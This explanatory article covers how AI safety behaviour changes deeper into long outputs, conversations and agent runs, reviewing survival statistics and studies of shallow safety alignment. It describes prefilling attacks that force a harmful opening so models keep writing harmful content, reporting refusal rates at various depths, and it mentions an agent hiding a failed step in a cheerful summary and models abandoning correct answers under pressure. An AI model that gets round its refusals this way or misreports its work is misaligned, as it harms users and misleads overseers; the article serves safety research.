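# Does AI safety behaviour weaken deeper into long outputs? Measuring it by length and position

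## What does it mean for safety to depend on length and position?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and, with the right software, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and follow instructions, then test whether the training worked. Most of these tests consist of one request and one answer, or a few exchanges. In ordinary use, the models also write long reports, hold conversations over many days and work through jobs that take hundreds of separate actions. Safety depends on length or position if a bad sentence or action is more or less likely late in such work than at its start.

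### Tokens, turns and steps

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token comes to about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

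P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it writes. Only its input text changes. So if a model refuses a request at the start of a session and grants the same request at the end, the difference must come from the text added in between and what training taught the model to do with such text, or from chance, since the software picks tokens partly at random.

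The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for the company's newer models, with up to 128,000 tokens in a single response. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so one response could run to about 320 pages. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as tokens accumulate, which engineers call context rot. That warning is about finding and using information, so refusals might decline at the same rate, at a different rate, or not at all.

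A conversation usually opens with a system prompt, text that the company running the product places before the user's first message to set rules or a role. Users often cannot see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. After the system prompt, the user and model take turns. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls each message a turn and each pair of messages a round, while other writers call the pair a turn. Turn depth avoids this ambiguity by counting the exchanges between user and model before the current one, so the first reply in a conversation has turn depth zero.

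An agent is a model with access to tools, such as programs that search the web, run code or send mail. To use a tool, the model writes a message called a tool call. The program runs, the surrounding software adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. One action and its result make up a step, and the sequence of steps is a trajectory. An agent may take forty steps in response to one user message. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate in the context. Long sessions eventually outgrow the context window. ChatGPT then cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts remain in the context. Anthropic's software can instead replace earlier messages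 with a summary, which is called compaction.

### Three behaviours and how testers score them

Refusal means declining a harmful request. To score it, a tester sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) labels each response safe or unsafe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They had GPT-4 judge the responses and reported a harmfulness rate, the share of test cases with a harmful output.

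Developers now tend to count safe responses rather than refusals, because a model can often answer part of a risky question without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions break none of the company's safety policies. OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic likewise reports harmless responses and over-refusals for Claude Opus 5, and treats single requests separately from longer conversations. The Astra card includes multi-turn attacks, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Because n counts attempts, the score doesn't show whether the model failed at the second message or the twentieth.

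Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to think false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The test first puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A grader model turns each answer into a definite value. The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Evasive answers and cases where the model shows no stable belief do not count as lies. The automatic verdict matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples.

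Suppose a bridge opened in 1937, but a model writes in a brochure that it opened in 1932. If the model also says 1932 when asked directly, it has made an honest error. If it says 1937 when asked directly, but wrote 1932 because the client wanted an older bridge, it has lied. Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, none newer than early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

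If false statements become more common towards the end of a long answer, a test by position therefore has to check what the model believed at that point, because the increase alone doesn't show dishonesty. This check is harder than in a short test because a long conversation contains a lot of new evidence, which might change the belief itself. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer such evidence for this reason. The neutral question therefore has to be asked at the same depth, with the same history in context, rather than in a fresh chat.

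The count also depends on how honesty is defined. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so a fictional character's lies don't count as breaches. OpenAI counts deliberate withholding as lying when the missing information would materially change the user's understanding, whereas the MASK test covers only explicit falsehoods. An agent that ended forty steps of work with a cheerful summary and deliberately left out the step that failed could therefore pass MASK while breaking OpenAI's standard.

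Instruction adherence means obeying a rule that still applies. Under the *Model Spec*, a rule stops applying if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, or if a later message of the same rank contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. A model that replies in French for ten exchanges and then switches to English because the user asked it to has obeyed throughout. Code can score adherence to simple rules. For the instruction to always reply in French, Li and colleagues ran each reply through a language detector and used the detector's probability that the reply was French as the score.

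Less mechanical rules need a grader with a written standard. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance would look like. A grader model rates every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time, against 72% for the older GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to 50 turns, describes existing tests of instruction following as single-turn or short. Published compliance rates therefore mostly measure behaviour in the first few exchanges.

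### Five meanings of length

"It gets worse as things get longer" can refer to at least five different quantities. In an invented example, an agent helps a charity with its donor records in a session of 30 exchanges. The system prompt is 1,500 tokens long and includes a rule, starting at the 600th token, never to put a donor's home address in a reply. In the 24th exchange, the user asks what happened to a donor's receipt. The agent makes four tool calls to look it up, then 310 tokens into its reply it writes, "Her receipt went to 14 Mill Lane." That sentence breaks the rule, and how far in it occurs depends on which quantity is measured.

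| Quantity | What it counts | Value for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Output position | Tokens the model has already written in its current response | 310 |
| Turn depth | Exchanges before the present one | 23 |
| Step number | Actions, each with its result, since the session began | 57 |
| Context length | Tokens the model is reading as it begins the sentence, whoever wrote them | 86,000 |
| Place of the instruction | Where the rule stands in the input | Token 600, which is 85,400 tokens back |

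The last row applies equally to a harmful item, such as a dangerous request in the middle of a long document. The figure of 310 in the first row depends on where the tester starts counting. Here the count starts from the last tool result. Counting from the user's message would add the text of the four tool calls, along with any reasoning, and give a larger number. Either starting point is defensible if the tester states it.

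The five often rise together, which is why people confuse them, but an experimenter can vary most of them separately. If the user repeats the rule in the 24th exchange, there is now a copy close by, but turn depth and step number don't change. If the software compacts the history after the 20th exchange, context length might drop to 12,000 tokens while turn depth remains 23. Padding, filler text that leaves the task unchanged, lengthens the context without changing output position. But output position can't increase without lengthening the context, because every token the model writes is added to it. A test of output position therefore needs a comparison in which the context grew by the same amount for another reason.

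There is some evidence that the distinction reflects a real difference in how models process text. Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh each earlier token when they compute the next one. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023. The share stayed nearly level within a reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. In that model, at least, 300 more tokens of the model's own writing did not affect attention to the system prompt in the same way as 300 more tokens of conversation.

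### Total length and position

The sentence about Mill Lane came in the 24th of 30 exchanges. Its position is 24 and the total length is 30, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other. A long response may be worse throughout or only at its end.

Suppose two models' answers are divided into blocks of 500 tokens. Both models break a rule in 1% of blocks when answers are one block long, and in an average of 4% when answers are four blocks long. In the longer answers, model A's rate is 4% in every block, while model B's is 1% in the first three blocks and 13% in the fourth. A report that the rate is four times as high in long answers would be correct for both models but would hide this difference. Model A's rate is already higher in the first block, perhaps because requests that call for long answers are harder or more dangerous, and capping length might not help.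 Model B's long answers are as safe as its short ones for the first 1,500 tokens, so a tester who stopped reading there would miss the increase.

To separate the effects of length and position, a tester compares the same position across answers of different total length, then different positions within answers of the same total length. The tester reports the position-conditional rate, which is the share of cases reaching a given position in which behaviour is unsafe at that position. Where a single failure is enough to decide the outcome, two related statistics are used. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at a position given none before it, and the survival curve plots the share of runs with no failure yet. If the first block is worse in longer answers, total length cannot be the cause, because it is not yet determined when the model writes that block. Something earlier, most likely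 the request, must cause both the greater length and the worse behaviour.

### Candidate causes

Researchers and developers have several explanations for why behaviour might change with length, and more than one could be true at once.

- Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues argue, and leave later tokens close to what the model would have written without it.
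- Attention may spread over more text as a session grows, so that less of it falls on the system prompt, which is how Li and colleagues propose to explain instruction drift, a gradual fall in obedience to an earlier instruction that still applies.
- The model may imitate earlier text in its context, whether its own lapses or the other party's manner.
- Pressure may accumulate, for instance when a user makes the same demand again and again or an agent runs into one obstacle after another.
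- The instruction may no longer be there, because the software cut or summarised the part of the history that held it.
- A longer run has more chances to fail, a point that OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes about persistent agents: at a constant, independent risk of 1% per step, about 26% of 30-step runs would contain at least one failure, although the last step is no riskier than the first.

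## Why can an average over whole responses mislead, and what replaces it?

Suppose a tester divides the long answers of two hypothetical models into ten equal segments and finds that each model breaks a rule in 5% of segments overall. The steady model has a 5% violation rate in every segment, while the late model has a rate of 0.5% in each of the first nine and 45.5% in the tenth. Their averages are the same, but a user who needs only the first nine segments is better off with the late model. If segments fail independently, 4% of the late model's nine-segment answers contain a violation, compared with 37% of the steady model's. Over all ten segments, the late model does worse, with violations in 48% of its answers compared with 40% for the steady model.

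A single pass-or-fail verdict on an agent's whole run can also mislead. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and concluded that such verdicts become less informative as tasks get longer. The alternative is to report what happens at each position, which can be done in three ways.

### Rate, hazard and survival

Let k be the number of a segment, turn or step. The position-conditional rate is

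p(k) = (cases unsafe at k) / (cases that reach k)

The hazard counts only first failures:

h(k) = (cases whose first failure is at k) / (cases that reach k with no earlier failure)

To survive past k, a run must get through every position up to k, so the chances multiply:

S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

Say 100 runs all reach step 2. Five fail at step 1, and eight fail at step 2, including four of the five that had already failed. Then p(2), the share of all runs that fail at step 2, is 8 out of 100, or 8%. But h(2), which counts only runs that were clean through step 1, is 4 out of 95, or 4.2%. S(2), the share of runs still clean after step 2, is 0.95 × 0.958, or 0.91, which matches the 91 runs that never failed.

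The choice between p(k) and the hazard h(k) depends on the harm. If an agent leaks a password, the first leak does most of the damage, so h(k) is the better measure. If a chatbot mistakenly switches from French to English at the fifth turn and never switches back, p(k) stays at 100%, but h(k) is undefined after that turn because the first failure has already happened. Only p(k) can show whether a chatbot returns to French.

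Both need the right denominator, which published figures often lack. In an analysis of 170 unsafe agent runs, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that 93 first went wrong within two turns. All 170 runs were in the sample because they failed, and the figure leaves out how many safe runs were still going at each turn, so it can't show whether early turns are more dangerous. In runs capped at four turns, a constant hazard of 1% per turn would also put about half of the first failures in the first two turns.

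### Runs that end without a failure

Many runs end before anything goes wrong, often because they hit a step limit. The tester then knows only that the first failure, if there was going to be one, would have come later. Statisticians call such a run censored.

Counting censored runs, those cut off before they fail, as successes can make the failure rate look too low. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs and gives 40 of them, chosen at random, a limit of 10 steps and the other 60 a limit of 20. Ten runs fail in the first 10 steps, four of them among the short runs. The other 36 short runs stop there. Of the 54 runs that continue, 11 fail in steps 11 to 20. Dividing the 21 failures by all 100 runs gives 21%, which is too low because 36 runs stopped before they could fail in steps 11 to 20. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as it lasted. For each stretch of steps, it calculates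 the share of runs entering the stretch that got through without failing, then multiplies these shares together. Here, 90/100 × 43/54 is about 0.72, so about 28% of runs would fail by step 20.

This works only if the runs that stopped would have fared like those that continued. That assumption is reasonable when a run ends at a limit fixed in advance, but much less so when the agent stops because it has finished or expects trouble. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, therefore treats completing the task and stopping safely as endings that compete with failure, and only an exhausted budget as censoring. A finished run has no further steps, so there is no need to estimate what the agent would have done in them.

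When a run can end in more than one way, the measured rate also depends on how many attempts the budget allows. If an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of finishing and a 1% chance of overstepping its limits, it oversteps within ten attempts in 9.2% of runs. If both chances are 10%, it does so in 44.6% of runs. With no cap on attempts, half of all runs would end in overstepping in both cases. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 grouped running out of budget with failure.

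*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) shows how much censored cases can matter. The study asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, factual questions from a set of 700. It kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, then pushed back up to eight times with doubt, insults or appeals to experts, for a total of 36,951 turns. A conversation failed at the first round in which the model abandoned its correct answer. In a held-out set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average at round 5.7, and 52 lasted all eight rounds. Using 5.7 as the models' typical endurance would leave out the longest-lasting conversations, which make up more than a third of the set.

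Restricted mean survival time includes the runs that never fail. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit, which equals the average position of the first failure when runs that never fail count as reaching the limit. With a limit of ten segments, it is 8.0 for the steady model and 9.8 for the late one. The late model lasts longer on average but fails in more of its answers, so this number can't replace the curve either.

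Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used these methods in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* on 84,540 runs with eight models, none newer than 2025. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. They report that the model took it at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%, with a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. A run that waited to the end seems to count as 19 steps, because if it counted as 20, the waiting runs alone would bring the mean to 16.49, which is already above the reported figure. The raw count of runs that took the smaller reward is 14,025, which is 16.6% of the total rather than 17.6%, probably because the researchers averaged over experimental conditions of unequal size.

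The rules allowed the model to take the reward at any time. The "failure" in this study is a lack of patience, so its curves don't directly measure refusals or honesty. They are more useful for showing how a hazard can be read or misread.

### More failures in longer runs need no decay

Longer runs have more chances to fail, so the share with at least one failure grows even if the chance of failure at each step (the hazard) stays constant. With a 1% hazard, that share is 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n steps, or about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. So if 100-step runs fail about six times as often as 10-step runs, that is not evidence that behaviour gets worse as a run goes on.

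A fairer comparison converts each figure back to an average hazard. If a share F of n-step runs fail, the constant hazard that would produce that share is

h = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

If 80% of the 100-step runs had failed instead of 63%, the average hazard would be 1.6% per step, and exposure alone could not explain the difference from the short runs. The cause could be decay, but the long tasks could also be riskier from their first step.

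### Selection among survivors

The hazard measured over a mixed group of runs can change even when each run's own hazard stays constant. If half of 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 20% and the other half have a constant hazard of 1%, the high-hazard runs tend to fail and drop out earlier. The remaining runs are increasingly the low-hazard ones, so the measured hazard falls.

| Step | Risky runs still clean before it | Safe runs still clean before it | Hazard over all runs |
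|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 205 | 480 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 67 | 457 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 7 | 413 | 1.3% |

A tester who plotted the last column might conclude that the agent becomes safer as the run goes on. Selection can also hide a real deterioration. If every run's hazard doubled from step 6 onwards, the pooled hazard at step 10 would be 3.8%, still far below the 10.5% at the start.

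Pooling answers of different lengths can also produce an apparent deterioration. Suppose half of all requests get answers of two segments with a 1% violation rate per segment, and the other half, on more dangerous subjects, get answers of eight segments with a 5% rate. The pooled rate is 3% in the first two segments and 5% from the third onwards. It rises because the shorter, safer answers have ended, not because any answer got worse.

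Capability researchers have already debated whether the hazard is constant. The evaluator METR measures how AI agents' success rates fall on tasks that take humans longer. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up his earlier view that the hazard is constant, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), to METR's data. The hazard falls over time when k is below 1, and Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

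Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of this form with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty. Zhao simulated such tasks and got a fitted k of 0.53. The fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within a task, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

Running each task several times helps because runs of the same task share its difficulty, so if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, repeated runs will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, although the method depends on assumptions that can't be checked with those data. For now, Ord's change of mind looks premature.

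The marshmallow runs show selection in safety-style data. Their pooled hazard has a sharp spike at the start and a low tail, much like the table above, and the runs certainly differed in how likely they were to end early. GPT-4o-mini accounted for 15 of the 13,780 early endings that Bogdanov and colleagues classified, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for 4,545. Some prompts told the model that it was a child, which multiplied the odds of taking the reward at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike shrank. The later hazard is therefore low at least partly because the runs most likely to end early had already ended.

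One of their side measurements shows this more clearly. In some conditions, each agent could see how many of its peers had already taken the reward. For any one agent, that share can only rise. Yet the average over agents still waiting sometimes fell, because agents that had seen many peers take the reward were more likely to take it themselves and leave the sample.

Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, had a second rise in hazard between minutes 14 and 19. Mixing runs with constant hazards can't explain this rise, because the pooled hazard would then fall or stay level. The hazard must have gone up in at least some runs.

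Selection may also explain why conversations in *Time-to-Inconsistency* appeared to survive longer when they had accumulated more change. Li, Krishnan and Padman scored how much the user's messages changed in meaning from one round to the next. Abrupt changes went with a much higher hazard, but a higher running total went with longer survival, which they take as a sign that models adapt. However, a conversation that lasts eight rounds has more time to accumulate change than one that fails at round two. They argue that the result is not an artefact because two kinds of statistical model agree, but both used the same conversations. In their own grouping of conversations, the quarter with the most accumulated change had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more in the low-risk group, so the protective effect is not established.

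Combining different kinds of task can even reverse a ranking. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 office and technical tasks and graded the risk at each step by the data the agent had read and the tools it had used. Over all tasks together, an agent at "mild" risk had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while one at "critical" risk had a 29.5% chance. Mild states were most common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, the chance of a violation rose with the risk level, as expected.

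### Accuracy per step is not a hazard

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) appears to show decay directly, though in capability and not safety. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3 and including GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The models had to keep account balances, track a variable, edit a string or follow a hidden chain by calling a tool, and a program checked the result.

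On the chain task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, and none succeeded in more than a third of runs at sixteen. Mittal describes such declines with the formula rᴴ, where r is the chance of getting one step right and H is the number of steps. Of the three shapes Mittal compared, this one fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The formula assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failure is 1 − r at every step, so a good fit means that the collapse can be explained without models becoming less reliable at later steps.

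Mittal nevertheless concludes that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But those averages include steps after the first error. In these tasks a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too, and Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered. Accuracy per step is therefore closer to survival than to hazard, and survival falls even when the hazard is constant and above zero. With a constant hazard of 2% per step and no recovery, accuracy would average 0.90 over the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 0.60 over the last ten.

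The figures might even point in the opposite direction. If no agent ever recovered from an error, accuracy would have dropped from 1 to an average of 0.58 within the first third of the run, and then only to 0.44 by the last third. The pooled hazard, which is the rate of first errors among runs with no earlier error, would then have fallen steeply, as it does when the weakest runs fail first. Checking this would require counting those first errors.

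The study's average r of 0.61 has a similar problem. From it, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 on tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 on tasks of 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02 and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but Mittal most likely raised each model-and-task combination's r to the power of the number of steps and then averaged the results. For example, if 40% of combinations had an r of 0.995 and the rest 0.35, the average r would be 0.61, and the average success rate would be 0.38 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100, close to the published figures.

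If so, the projection describes a mixture of model and task combinations, some of which keep working for a long time while most fail almost at once. It doesn't describe any one agent, so a company that used the 0.42 to plan for its own agent could be badly wrong in either direction.

Mittal's most useful experiment varied the history the model could read. In the ordinary version, instructions arrived one per message and the whole history stayed in the context. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36%. When the software shortened the context to recent messages and a record of the current state, each doubling cut the odds by 50%. When all the instructions came in a single message, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version.

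Mittal's experiment cut the agent's history, which removed the agent's own earlier reasoning along with the extra tokens. The result shows that losing that reasoning hurts, but it doesn't establish Mittal's inference that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not. A long context might still do harm of its own, and Zhao has evidence that it can.

### Natural and forced positions

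A model reaches a natural position through its own writing. Natural positions show how often failures occur at a given depth in ordinary use, but the results are affected by selection, because only some runs get that far and each has its own history. At a forced position, the experimenter has replaced what the model would have written with other text. Forced positions show what the model does at that depth after a given history. The experimenter can remove selection by giving every case the same history, but that history may be one the model would never have produced.

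Zhao used both kinds in an arithmetic task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, worked through a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Among runs with no earlier error, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 of the short version, and 13.4% failed in the same steps of the long one. A hazard "at step 20" therefore means little unless the tester also states the task's total length.

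Most of the difference seems to come from the input. In an experiment with 100 new chains, Zhao lengthened the lists of numbers in the prompt but still asked for only 24 results. The 144 extra tokens lowered the share of runs with all 24 results correct by 11.5 percentage points. Once the lists were long, asking for more results made little difference. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, the longer lists explained only about half of the drop, and asking for more results also mattered.

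Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Failures fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six steps, about the same as in the short version, so the later calculations were no harder in themselves. The restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier working, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. It also doesn't predict how the model will do when it reaches step 25 unaided, possibly having already made a mistake.

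The gap between the two kinds of position is even wider for refusals. A model that declines a harmful request usually stops after a few sentences. Most answers that reach 500 tokens come from cases where the model had already agreed to help, so the natural rate of unsafe text at token 500 will be high whether or not the model has become less willing to refuse. To test whether it can still refuse at that point, an experimenter has to give it a partly written answer of that length to continue.

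## Does a model still refuse once its answer is under way?

A chat model that receives a harmful request usually refuses in its first sentence. But if an experimenter forces the answer to open as though the model had agreed, most models rarely go back to refusing. Qi and colleagues made this result widely known in 2024. They attribute it to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. They acknowledge that several groups had already noticed similar patterns. They added a test of how deep the training goes and a way to deepen it.

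### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to refuse, with the same model after safety training, called the aligned model. Aligned models refuse in very uniform language. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

That opening prevents most harmful answers, even in a model that was never trained to refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the experimenters forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, a Google model, the same words cut it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model can already continue one. Safety training could therefore produce a nearly perfect score on a standard test by teaching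 only the opening words.

To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions at each token. For position k in a given answer y to a request x, it is

D(k) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two versions give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.34 (with natural logarithms). If the aligned model gives them 25% and 75%, it is only 0.007.

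A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused wrote harmful answers to the 330 requests, and the researchers computed D(k) along these answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. This means that in the middle of a harmful answer, the aligned model makes nearly the same next-token predictions as the base model. If the aligned model still had a good chance of breaking off at a typical token, the divergence would be high there too, because the base model would hardly ever break off. But D(k) is an average across answers, so it could miss a tendency to break off only at certain points, such as the ends of paragraphs, which fall at different positions in different answers.

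Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 grade the result. The share of harmful continuations rose from near zero with no tokens supplied to 42.1% with 5, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. About three-quarters of the rise came within the first 5 tokens, and the share barely rose after 20. If the model had gradually lost its willingness to refuse as it wrote, the share would have kept climbing. At 40 tokens, 43% of the continuations were still not harmful, so even this old model kept some resistance.

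Standard tests miss the problem because they send a request and grade the answer, which only measures how likely the model is to give a harmful answer as a whole. The probability of that answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make it tiny by lowering the first token's probability alone. The tests can't show that the later tokens' probabilities are still close to the base model's.

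Further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of each response close to the original model's and only loosely constrained the rest. The share then rose to just 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good, so much of the damage from the harmless training was in those first tokens.

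### Why training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues give two reasons, one for each common kind of training. In supervised training, a model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets hardly any practice in recovering from one.

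Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that a model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal because of autoregressive consistency, their name for a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. In its strict form, this means that after some position t_c, the base model gives the next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε, for any ε, however small. In supervised training, the loss at a token with probability p is −log p, and the resulting push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95, while one at 99% gets 0.01. Once "I apologize, but I cannot" is in place, the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training on those tokens changes it very little. Lyu and colleagues prove that under the strict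 form of consistency, and with small enough training steps, the probabilities at late positions stay close to the base model's.

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B don't satisfy the assumption. Their average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound in the proof is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the argument, in which models learn less from later tokens than from early ones. This effect probably acts alongside the lack of practice that Qi and colleagues describe.

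An experiment on small models supports the idea that a model complies after an agreeable opening because it tends to continue the text already there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced such an opening on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its refusals fell from 100 out of 100 harmful requests to 3. Kwon then blocked the early part of a base model's response from attending to the forced words. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other text. A base model has no safety training for the opening to overcome, so the opening's effect on it must come from the general tendency to continue existing text. In the safety-trained model, Kwon found a small additional effect that this tendency doesn't explain.

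If continuation is the cause, the effect should depend on the text just written, not on the distance from the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage part-way through a refusal. When the passage was 25 tokens long, Llama-2-7B-Chat, after some further training on ordinary refusals, then produced harmful content in 76.6% of cases. The figure was 75.3% when harmful text of the same length came at the beginning, so the refusal before the passage gave almost no protection.

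To address this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer could run for up to 100 tokens before switching to a refusal. When the response already began with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the improvement is fairly specific to the situation used in training. After Lyu and colleagues trained the model in a similar way, it continued harmfully in 3.8% of cases when 25 harmful tokens came at the start of the response, and in 18.4% when the harmful text came partway through a refusal. Training on the second situation reduced that figure to 2.7%.

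### Refusal from 25 to 2,500 tokens

Forty tokens is about two sentences. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the curve to 2,500 tokens, or several pages. Because well-trained models seldom write long harmful answers, the team generated them with a GPT model it had trained to misbehave. They started the tested model's response with the first d tokens of one of these answers, let the model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. The requests came from four public sets, including AdvBench and the set used by Qi and colleagues.

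| Model | Harmful tokens in place | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several open chat models as released, including gpt-oss | 25 | Under 10% (AdvBench), from about 100% with none in place |
| Gemma-2-9B as released | 500 | 0% to 1.3%, depending on the request set |
| Gemma-2-9B with deeper training | 500 | 47% to 61%, depending on the request set |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | Under 25% (AdvBench) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Greater depths, up to 2,500 | Falls to roughly 0% to 15% |

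The released chat models, which Zhang and colleagues call base models despite their safety training, lost nearly all their refusals within a sentence or two. The deeper-trained Gemma was trained to recover within the first hundred tokens, using the method of Qi and colleagues. It still refused about half the time at 500 tokens, so the effect of the training extends to greater depths but weakens. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, kept refusing further into its answers than most of the open models, but it eventually lost most of its refusals too.

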